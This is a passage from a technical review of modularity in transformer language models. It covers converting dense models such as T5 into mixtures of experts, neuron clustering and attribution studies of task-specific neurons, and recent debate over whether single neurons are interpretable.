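where $a_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation for token $x$ after the ReLU. If the two tokens in the table were all the data, neurons 1 and 4 would have a link of 8 × 4 = 32, and neurons 4 and 5 a link of 1 × 8 = 8. Graph-partitioning software then looks for equal groups that cut as little link weight as possible. It merges strongly linked neurons into larger units, splits the smaller graph that results, and finally swaps individual neurons between groups while this reduces the cut. In the example, the best equal split gives the same two experts as before. The approach resembles the graph clustering of Filan and colleagues, but here the lines measure joint activity on real text instead of the strength of the weights.

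### Predicting which experts a token needs

The ideal router would pick the experts with the largest total activation, but it would have to compute every neuron first, so it is useful only for measuring how well a practical router could do. Zhang and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to predict each expert's total activation from the token's vector. For each feed-forward layer, they collected about 500,000 vectors from the task's training data and trained the router for several minutes on one graphics processor.

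T5-Large, a 700-million-parameter model, has 4,096 neurons in each layer, which were split into 128 experts of 32 neurons each. With this split, the router has less than 2% as many weights as the layer. On one task, the router's choices were about 80% accurate in the half of T5 that reads the input and about 70% in the half that writes the answer.

### Accuracy and speed after conversion

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, training each one further on a single task, and then converted them. The three main tasks were judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), deciding how two sentences relate logically (MNLI) and answering reading-comprehension questions (RACE). The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of the feed-forward weights for each token. The largest model kept nearly 98% of its performance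 on the first two tasks with 10% of its neurons, while the smallest needed 30% to 40% for the same result.

They also tested experts made of random neurons. The table gives T5-Large's percentage accuracy when it uses 20% of its feed-forward neurons.

| Grouping | Router | Sentiment | Sentence pairs | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | none | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
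| Incoming weights | trained | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation | trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Incoming weights | ideal | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Co-activation | ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |

With a trained router, the two clustering methods beat random groups by 1.3 to 4.0 points, so the clusters contain useful structure. But random groups came within 2.2 points of the full model when the router was ideal. On the sentiment task, only about 100 of a layer's 4,096 neurons fire for an average input, and selecting 20% of them keeps about 820. The split therefore worked mostly because so few neurons fire, and clustering helped mainly by making the router's choices easier to predict.

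T5-Large with co-activation experts also beat T5-Base, a smaller dense model with 200 million parameters. T5-Base scored 94.0, 86.4 and 71.7 on the three tasks, and the converted T5-Large scored 1.4, 1.1 and 7.3 points higher. The comparison is not quite fair, because at 20% the larger model still uses roughly 330 million weights per token. Across ten datasets, conversion lowered T5-Large's score by 1.5 points on average, and retraining only the neurons' outgoing weights and constant terms reduced the drop to 0.3 points.

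Zhang and colleagues measured speed on short texts of 64 tokens. The speedups below are relative to the full T5-Large.

| Neurons used | Arithmetic | Intel processor | Nvidia V100 graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| 12.5% | 2.40 | 2.28 | 1.47 |

At 25%, the converted model runs twice as fast on an ordinary processor, but only 1.2 times as fast on the kind of chip that usually runs language models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to operations that are hard to run in parallel. We calculated the arithmetic column by assuming that feed-forward layers account for two thirds of the model's arithmetic and that the router adds none. At 25%, the model then does 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of the original arithmetic. Like other ways of skipping neurons, conversion saves no memory.

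### How ReLU and narrow tasks helped

ReLU's exact zeros made the method easier because skipping them causes no error and they give the router a clear target to learn. Zhang and colleagues switched models with other activation functions to ReLU before converting them. BERT, another Google model, uses GELU, a smooth function that gives small values instead of zeros for negative inputs. They replaced GELU with ReLU and continued pretraining for 400 steps, compared with about 10,000 for the original pretraining. The change lowered BERT's scores by 0.4 points on each of two tasks. After conversion, the new BERT kept 97% of its performance with 30% to 40% of its neurons, a larger share than T5 needed.

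Narrow tasks helped because a small error in a layer's output often leaves the answer unchanged. A sentiment classifier, for example, only has to choose between two answers. The router also learned from the same kind of text that it later processed. The converted models needed more experts for the harder reading questions than for the other two tasks, which fits this explanation. Narrow tasks did not make the activations sparser, since fine-tuning T5-Large for sentiment raised the average share of active neurons from 2.2% to 2.5%.

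Small errors introduced by the conversion matter more in a model that predicts text. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with T5-Small's architecture to fill in missing words. Its prediction error rose from 2.88 before conversion to 3.02 afterwards, even though the converted model could use 32 of its 64 experts for each input. With an ideal router, the error after conversion was 2.95.

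The routers' choices gave a first hint about what the experts do. In T5-Small, each expert would run for 20% of sentiment inputs if use were even, but some ran for more than 80% and others for less than 10%. The rarely used experts received inputs that resembled each other, while the often used ones received a mixture. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the rarely used experts may serve particular domains or tasks, but they did not identify any in this test.

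### Whether the experts have functions

Two years later, a group with the same first author examined what such experts do. This is the study that found more experts rich in word-sense neurons than chance would explain. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues defined 576 "sub-functions", each a question with two possible answers:

- 529 ask which of two senses a word has in a sentence.
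- 39 ask whether a statement of fact is true, with one sub-function for each type of relation.
- 8 come from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment.

The study scored every neuron on every sub-function by average precision. For each sentence, it took the neuron's highest activation on any token, then ranked the sentences from highest to lowest. At each sentence with the first answer, it calculated the share of sentences up to that point that had this answer. The score is the average of these shares. For example, if three of six sentences have the first answer and rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. The study also scored the reversed ranking and kept the better result, so a useless neuron scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

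For each sub-function, the study marked the top 1% of neurons in a layer and counted how many fell into each of the layer's 16 experts. If the marked neurons were scattered at random, the counts would follow a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite set without replacement. The study called an expert a "functional expert" if the probability of its count under random scattering was below 0.001. For example, in a layer of 3,200 neurons split into 16 experts of 200, each sub-function has 32 marked neurons, so the eight task sub-functions produce 256 marks, an average of 16 per expert. An expert would need about 30 to pass the threshold.

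The test assumes that the sub-functions are independent, but the same neurons are often good at several of them. A random group can therefore pass if it happens to contain a few such neurons, so the comparison with random groups matters more than the threshold. For factual knowledge, 21% of T5's clustered experts passed, compared with 6% of random groups.

The experts that passed held on average 2.0 times the expected share of marked neurons for word senses, 2.7 times for facts and 3.3 times for tasks. The expected share is 1%, so even in a functional expert for tasks, only about 3% of the neurons were among the best for a typical task. The functions also overlapped. Neurons that were good at factual questions were also good at tasks more often than chance would predict, and the researchers acknowledge that their three categories may not match the way the model divides its work.

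To test cause and effect, they split each layer into 96 experts and added random noise to the ones that best predicted the answers to four language tasks. They added noise only in the last four layers, where neurons predicted task answers best. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, or about 3% of all experts in the model, lowered accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6%, adding noise to whole experts lowered accuracy more than adding it to the same number of top neurons chosen individually. This suggests that neurons in the same expert work together.

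The result does not establish that these experts are modules for particular tasks. The damage extended to five tasks that were not used to choose the experts, and the study did not compare them with randomly chosen experts. Noise also activates neurons that would normally be silent, so it may do more harm than removing the neurons.

A gentler test used Switch Transformer, a Google model pretrained with experts. After brief fine-tuning, the model averaged 74.5% on seven tasks when its last four layers could use only functional experts, compared with 72.8% with an equal number of other experts and 73.2% with all experts. These gaps are small, given that results on single tasks typically varied by one to three points between runs.

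### When the functions settle during training

Zhang and colleagues also pretrained T5 and Switch Transformer from scratch for 200,000 steps, saving a copy every 5,000. For each sub-function, they ranked the experts by how well their neurons predicted the answer and compared the rankings in successive copies. The correlation between rankings reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts, but only after about 75% for individual neurons. They conclude that a model first forms a coarse modular structure, and that the functions of individual neurons stabilize later.

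An average over many neurons is usually steadier than a single neuron, so part of this difference was expected. Random groups of neurons, used as a control, settled more slowly than the real experts. However, the T5 experts came from clustering the finished model and applying the same groups to the earlier copies. The experiment therefore shows when the groups in the final model took on steady roles, but not whether clustering an early copy would have found the same groups.

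In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) later applied the same weight clustering to a larger model, Mistral 7B, and found that the clusters matched task-specific neurons better in the early and late layers.

### Using experts to improve fine-tuning

The third experiment, from *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023), tested whether splitting a model into experts before fine-tuning would make it learn a task better. The method is called Emergent Mixture-of-Experts (EMoE).

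They clustered the neurons in one or two of the later feed-forward layers by their incoming weights, which they call key vectors, usually into 64 experts. The router needs no training because it scores each expert by comparing the token with the average of that expert's key vectors. In the six-neuron example, the average is (11/3, 2/3) for expert A and (4/3, 10/3) for expert B. The token (2, −1) scores 6.7 with A and −0.7 with B, so A runs. Each score equals the average input to the activation function across the expert's neurons, so a high score suggests that many of them will fire. During fine-tuning, only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring experts were active for each token.

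The main tests used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On eight language tasks, EMoE raised the average score of BERT-Large from 84.4 to 85.1 and that of GPT2-XL from 84.6 to 85.5. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, it raised Llama-30B from 56.2 to 57.1 and Llama2-7B from 47.0 to 47.6. When Qiu and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama2-7B, EMoE reached 48.1, compared with 46.5 for ordinary fine-tuning and 46.8 for the model before fine-tuning. They ran these larger experiments only once, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

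The largest gain was with T5-Base trained on six small tasks together, where the average score rose from 65.7 to 73.3. Almost two thirds of this gain came from one task, working out what a pronoun refers to, where the score rose from 34.6 to 63.5.

The choice of clusters affected performance. On six tasks with BERT-Large, EMoE gained 0.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning, while experts made of random neurons lost 0.1. Running the lowest-scoring experts instead of the highest-scoring ones lost 0.5.

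Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the experts helped during training or during use. When they fine-tuned a model normally and split it into experts only for testing, its average score was 72.1, the same as without experts. When they fine-tuned with experts and merged them back into an ordinary layer for testing, the score was 73.0, the same as with the experts still in place. The benefit therefore comes entirely from training. They suggest that switching off some neurons stops those neurons from contributing knowledge that interferes with the new task.

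This also means that EMoE does not reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. The model gives its best results as an ordinary dense model, and skipping experts at that stage does not improve accuracy. Nor did EMoE speed up training. With a public software library for mixtures of experts, it was about 10% slower than ordinary fine-tuning on average. The researchers' own version computed all the neurons' activations before blanking out the unselected experts, and it took 1,545 seconds instead of 1,396 for Llama2-7B. Converting more layers would not have solved the problem, because it lowered accuracy. In GPT2-XL, splitting every second layer throughout the model gave an average of 78.2 on four tasks, below the 78.9 of ordinary fine-tuning.

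The experts were also hard to interpret. Different tasks used different experts to some extent, but nearly all eight tasks relied on certain experts, such as number 33. QQP and MRPC are about whether sentences are paraphrases, while MNLI and RTE are about whether one sentence follows from another. Expert 19 was active on QQP and MNLI but hardly at all on MRPC and RTE, so its use did not follow the type of task. QQP and MNLI are the largest of the eight datasets and MRPC and RTE the smallest, but the experiment did not test whether dataset size or some property of the texts explains the pattern.

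### Conditions that have changed since

Most current models use SwiGLU, so they lack the exact zeros that MoEfication relied on. In *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, Ge (2026) describes an experimental model whose experts contain both SwiGLU and squared-ReLU neurons. About 86% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with practically none of the SwiGLU activations.

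The case for clustering by weights has also weakened. In *LLaMA-MoE*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2024) converted a gated Llama model into experts and continued its pretraining, and a random split gave better results than clustering by weights.

Switching a newer model back to ReLU, as Zhang and colleagues did with BERT, may not be enough to make MoEfication work. In *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2023) tried this with Gemma-2B, a gated Google model, and fine-tuned it on about a billion tokens. After MoEfication, its ability to predict text collapsed. They blame a few extremely large activations, which appear in large models and prevent the router from learning reliable choices. On yes-or-no questions that the original model answered with 68% accuracy, the converted model kept 92% of that accuracy with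 70% of the computation. With half the computation it kept 75%, or about 52% correct answers, which is close to chance. A revised method that first made the activations sparser and used a different router kept 94%, also with half the computation. The 2021 expectation that larger models would be easier to convert because their activations were sparser thus did not hold for MoEfication itself.

The tasks have also changed. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task and trained its routers on the same data. A current assistant has to handle code, conversation and many languages with one set of weights, so its routers need training data that covers all these uses. It also writes long answers, in which an early mistake can affect everything that follows, so a loss of a few per cent in accuracy on a classification task is a poor guide to their quality.

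Training a mixture of experts from scratch, the alternative to conversion, has also improved. In a small word-filling test, Zhang and colleagues found that a mixture trained from scratch had a higher prediction error (3.09) than a dense model converted after training (3.02), and they concluded that training a dense model first could be the better option. Dai and colleagues later pretrained a mixture at a much larger scale that matched a dense model while using far less computation.

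EMoE depends least on the older conditions, since it does not need exact zero activations and it improved the gated Llama models as well as the older ones. However, its tests did not include harder problems such as mathematical reasoning, and the finished model is dense, so it offers no way to skip neurons.

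## Which neurons large models use for which tasks

The experiments on T5 grouped neurons first and then looked for each group's function. Researchers can also start with tasks, find the neurons that each task depends on, and check whether similar tasks depend on the same ones. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* with models of up to 123 billion parameters, about forty times the size of the largest T5 in the conversion experiments.

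Han and colleagues took their categories from neuroscience. The human brain has largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning (such as mathematics and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people's minds. They wanted to know whether a language model separates the same four domains, even though nothing in its training requires it to.

### Tracing an answer to its neurons

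A neuron can be active during a task without affecting the answer. Han and colleagues therefore used minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. An example is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", with the answers 101 and 102. They ran both prompts through the model and applied attribution patching, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the choice between the two answers:

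$$\text{attribution}_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for each prompt, and $P$ is the model's preference for the original answer, meaning its score for 101 minus its score for 102. The last factor is how fast $P$ changes as the neuron's activation rises. Three invented neurons show how the formula works.

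| Neuron responds to | Activation for 86 + 15 | Activation for 86 + 16 | Difference | Effect on preference per unit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a final 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| odd numbers, unused in the answer | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| the plus sign | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the neuron for a final 5 gets a high score, because it both responds to the difference between the prompts and affects the answer. The plus-sign neuron scores zero even though the model could not add without it.

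Attribution patching estimates every neuron's effect at once by assuming that the preference changes in proportion to each activation. Copying activations between the two runs one neuron at a time, as Nainani did in a small digit classifier, would be more exact. But each neuron would need its own run, and even Mistral Small, the smallest of the six models, has 1.3 million neurons.

The study covered 46 tasks. The 8 language tasks include choosing between "are" and "is" after "The keys on the table". The 20 formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and the output of short Python programs. The 9 physical tasks include predicting whether an object will float, and the 9 social tasks include saying how somebody feels after winning or losing a competition. Han and colleagues tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used only pairs where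 the model answered both versions correctly. For each task, they added up the scores across all pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

### How much the tasks share

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two lists of equal length with these overlaps would share about 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively.

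Random lists of this size would overlap by 0.05%, or by 0.2% if all the neurons lay in one quarter of the layers. Tasks from different domains share far more neurons than that, so the domains are distinct but not independent.

Han and colleagues then grouped the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. They had set the algorithm to produce four groups, so the result is evidence for which tasks belong together, but not for how many groups there are.

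Because attribution patching is an approximation, the researchers also tested the neurons by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the second task's alternative prompt. For example, if neurons selected for a different grammar task also encode that "keys" is plural, the model should tend to write "is" instead of "are". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points otherwise.

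| Domain of the selected neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning raises the average considerably. Of the 580 comparisons within a domain, 380 are between two formal tasks, and many of these pair closely related tasks, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the same domain and other domains was not statistically significant in the ablation test.

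### Whether the prompts explain the grouping

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so a model might group them by topic without doing the reasoning. As a control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly for 77% of the language pairs but for only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains, mostly because it preferred the same answer for both. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, which was borderline statistically significant.

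The data alone therefore do not produce the fourfold grouping. But GPT-2 mostly failed to distinguish between the reasoning prompts, so attribution patching had little to detect. A weak result was likely regardless of what causes the grouping in the larger models.

A more direct control grouped the tasks by the wording of their prompts, using four measures of similarity. The best measure used a separate model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Its groups matched the domains with a score of 0.39, half the score for groups based on neurons. After a statistical adjustment for similar wording, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, although this difference was smallest when the adjustment used the sentence model.

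These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Attribution patching measured the neurons at the last position before the answer, and all the arithmetic tasks have a number as their answer. These tasks could therefore share neurons that help write numbers, even if they share no reasoning. Comparing tasks from different domains that have the same kind of answer would help separate the two explanations.

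### Why these neurons are not enough to run a task

The lists for arithmetic contain the neurons that distinguish one answer from another. A minimal pair cancels out everything that both prompts need, such as reading the digits, recognising a sum and producing a number as the answer, so neurons that contribute equally to both prompts, like the plus-sign neuron, score zero. The experiment therefore does not show that a computer could run only the listed 0.1% of neurons and skip the other 99.9%. The ablation tests never ran a model on the listed neurons alone.

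*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the research group inneratom-ai, estimates how many neurons a model needs for ordinary text. The group kept only the most active neurons for each token and allowed the prediction error to rise by 2.9%. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons, and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, needed 21.5%. The share fell as the models grew, but the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even the largest model's share is more than 200 times the share on one of Han and colleagues' lists.

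The listed neurons are also less necessary than the main ablation results suggest. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas skipping a neuron only removes its contribution. Han and colleagues compared the two interventions in Qwen2.5-32B. For formal tasks, performance within the domain fell by 32.9 points with misleading activations but by only 6.2 points when they set the same neurons to zero. For physical tasks, it fell by 14.9 and 3.7 points respectively.

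Longer lists would let a computer skip more, but they are less specific. The table shows the overlap averaged across the six models and how much accuracy Qwen2.5-32B lost when the neurons received misleading activations.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap by chance | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
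| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Tasks in the same domain overlap more than four times as much as tasks in different domains among the top 0.1% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as much among the top 5%. Specialisation is thus concentrated in a few thousand neurons, and skipping those would save almost nothing. Skipping 5% would save slightly more, but groups that large also matter to other domains.

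All four domains rely mainly on neurons in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons also appear in the early ones. A computer running the model therefore cannot skip whole layers just because a prompt is about physics.

The lists are more useful for interpretability, because they let researchers predict what kind of error an intervention will cause. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B about a rubber band left in a hot car. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. When they did the same to the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, its grammar stayed intact but it reached wrong conclusions. This is a single example, but it agrees with the accuracy results.

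### Selecting neurons by activity

An earlier study of Mistral 7B and of ViT, a transformer that classifies images, selected neurons by how active they are and not by their effect on an answer. Pochinkov and colleagues used selective pruning, a method originally developed to make models forget a subject. It compares a neuron's average activation $|a_i|$ on a target type of text with its average on general text:

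$$S_i=\frac{\text{average of }|a_i|\text{ on the target text}}{\epsilon+\text{average of }|a_i|\text{ on general text}}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would select the neurons least specific to the target.) For each type of text, they removed the highest-scoring neurons until the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of that text had fallen by 20%. In Mistral, this meant removing 3.4% of the neurons on average, many more than are in Han and colleagues' lists.

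Some side effects occurred in related subjects. Removing the neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, also lowered scores on exam questions about anatomy, genetics and clinical knowledge. Other effects are harder to explain. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers damaged predictions of European Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons selected for those proceedings did. Removing the neurons for computer code raised the score on abstract algebra to 118% of its original value.

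Pochinkov and colleagues also ran the selection on a copy of each model with random, untrained weights. The pattern of overlaps between types of text partly resembled that in the trained model, so they suggest that some useful structure may be present before training. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar tokens, so they activate similar neurons even in a random network. Training did change the pattern. In Mistral, overlaps generally shrank, but those between closely related texts, such as two collections of medical writing, stayed the same or grew.

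With any method that selects neurons by activity, part of the apparent specialisation may therefore only reflect similarity between the inputs. Attribution patching is less prone to this problem because it also requires the neurons to affect the answer.

### Finding groups without naming the tasks

Both studies began with categories that the researchers had chosen. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm sort neurons and texts at the same time. Its input is a table in which $A_{ij}$ records how strongly neuron $i$ responds to text $j$, relative to that neuron's usual level. The algorithm divides the neurons of all layers into $K$ groups $U_1,\dots,U_K$ and the texts into matching groups $S_1,\dots,S_K$, and tries to maximise the product of two quantities:

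$$\xi=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\;j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|},\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_k \dfrac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The first quantity, $\xi$, is the average response of neurons to the texts in their own group. The second, $B$, penalises very small groups. Splitting six neurons and six texts into two groups, each with three neurons and three texts, gives $B=9$. Splitting them into one group with five of each and another with one of each gives $B=1.9$. Without $B$, the algorithm could score well by forming one huge group and several tiny ones.

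The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the group that gives the highest product, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes group. Yu and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Researchers used a language model to summarise the texts that most activated each group of neurons, and inferred labels such as programming, mathematics and writing. When they raised the number of groups from 10 to 20 in the 3-billion-parameter model, the programming group split into narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. Neurons in the information-retrieval group were mostly in lower layers, while the mathematics and code groups also included neurons in deeper layers.

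The main test of usefulness was whether a simple classifier could predict a text's category from the average activity of each group. With ten groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, it was correct for 75.4% of new texts, compared with 73.4% for the best of five standard clustering methods. With 20 groups, the figures were 81.8% and 79.9%.

This shows that the groups carry information about the topic, but random groups of neurons might carry much of it too. Yu and colleagues compared their groups only with those from clustering algorithms, not with random ones. The groups are also separate by construction, because the algorithm must put every neuron in exactly one of them. Yu and colleagues did not switch any groups off, so there is no evidence yet that a group is necessary for its topic, or that a model could handle the topic without the other groups. Until someone tests this, it is premature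 to call these clusters modules.

### Why larger components look less specialised

The skill groups that Bhandari and colleagues found in Llama-type models did not match standard cognitive categories, but those that Han and colleagues found largely did.

Much of the disagreement may come from the size of the parts each study examined. Bhandari and colleagues studied whole weight matrices, such as the up projection of one feed-forward layer, and measured how much of each matrix remained when they pruned the model for each of 174 sets of questions. Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains in the same layers. A single matrix would then serve all four domains, and measuring it as a whole would mostly average out the differences between its neurons. The two studies also defined skills differently. Bhandari and colleagues asked ChatGPT which skills each question required, while Han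 and colleagues built their tasks around known brain networks.

Fine-tuning only the matrices associated with a skill changed their weights more than the other strategies did, but fine-tuning all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues therefore advise against "rigid modular interventions" and recommend methods that draw on the whole network. Their experiment does not rule out gains from training selected neurons within each matrix.

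### Whether a single neuron has one main job

A group of neurons is easier to understand if each neuron has a clear meaning. For years, most researchers assumed such neurons were rare, because many neurons seemed polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. This assumption was a major reason for using sparse autoencoders instead.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the problem of neurons having several unrelated jobs had been overstated. A neuron in a gated model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata considered these two "poles" separately. In Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses turned out to have a common origin. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and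 later "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls the estimates preliminary and says they depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that feed-forward neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one role or one clearly dominant role, though some were truly polysemantic.

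*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

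The claim remains controversial. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. inneratom-ai raised a problem with neurons inside experts, which receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when k-means sorted the tokens instead of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the inputs. The group has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

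Neurons with clear functions would make a group easier to label, but they would not by themselves divide a model into domains. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its function is easy to describe, but skipping it for questions about computing would remove part of the answer when the answer is John the Ripper.

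Groups also remain useful when single neurons are readable, because one neuron rarely holds a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented related concepts. Single neurons may already be enough for some practical purposes. In the companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The selected neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A group of neurons therefore has to improve on its best individual members to be worth finding.

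## Converting current dense models into mixtures of experts

Gated layers lack the exact zeros that the first conversions relied on, but each neuron's gate opens further for some tokens than for others. In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used these gates to decide which neurons to group together, which let them turn a dense model into a mixture of experts without any training. They separately tested how much the converted model improves with further training.

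### Building experts from gate activations

Zhao and colleagues first run the dense model on five examples from each of 42 tasks (48 according to an appendix), such as translation, summarising and science questions. For each example, they average every neuron's gate activation, $\mathrm{Swish}(g_i\cdot x)$, over all tokens. This gives each neuron a profile of how strongly its gate activates on different kinds of text.

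Next, they calculate each neuron's coefficient of variation, which measures how much its activation differs between tasks:

$$\mathrm{CV}_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean size of the neuron's activation across tasks, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ again prevents division by zero. The following example uses two invented neurons.

| Neuron | Translation | Summarising | Sentiment | Science questions | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
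|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Zhao and colleagues count a neuron as specialised if its coefficient exceeds 0.6, so B is specialised and A is universal. The coefficient compares tasks rather than tokens, so a neuron that responds only to full stops would look universal, because full stops occur in every task. A router could still safely skip that neuron for most tokens.

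The share of specialised neurons in a layer, $r$, sets the size of that layer's shared expert. With the default settings, the shared expert receives a fraction $\alpha=0.7-0.5r$ of the layer's neurons. Suppose we divide a layer into 64 equal groups of neurons and run 48 for each token (25% sparsity). If 20% of the neurons are specialised, $\alpha$ is 0.6, so 38 groups form the shared expert and the router picks 10 of the other 26. If 80% are specialised, $\alpha$ is 0.3, so 19 groups are shared and the router picks 29 of the other 45. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first and last layers received larger shared experts than the middle layers.

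The coefficient sets only the size of the shared expert. Zhao and colleagues fill that expert with the neurons that have the highest average activation, so a specialised neuron that fires very strongly on a few tasks can end up there. They sort the remaining neurons into routed experts with balanced k-means, as in the T5 experiments, but cluster activation profiles instead of incoming weights.

The router needs no training either. It compares the token with the average gate vector of each routed expert's neurons. Qiu and colleagues had built their router from averaged key vectors in much the same way. Averaging has a weakness in both cases, because positive and negative values cancel out. Suppose a token gives the two neurons in one expert gate inputs of 6 and −6, and the two neurons in another expert 1 and 1. The averages are 0 and 1, so the router selects the second expert. But Swish turns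 these inputs into activations of about 6 and 0 in the first expert and 0.7 and 0.7 in the second, so the first expert has about four times the total activation.

Similar tasks activated similar specialised neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. This may only reflect similar text, as may the overlaps that Pochinkov and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues did not test an untrained network or remove individual experts to see which tasks the model then did worse on.

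### Accuracy with a quarter of the neurons skipped

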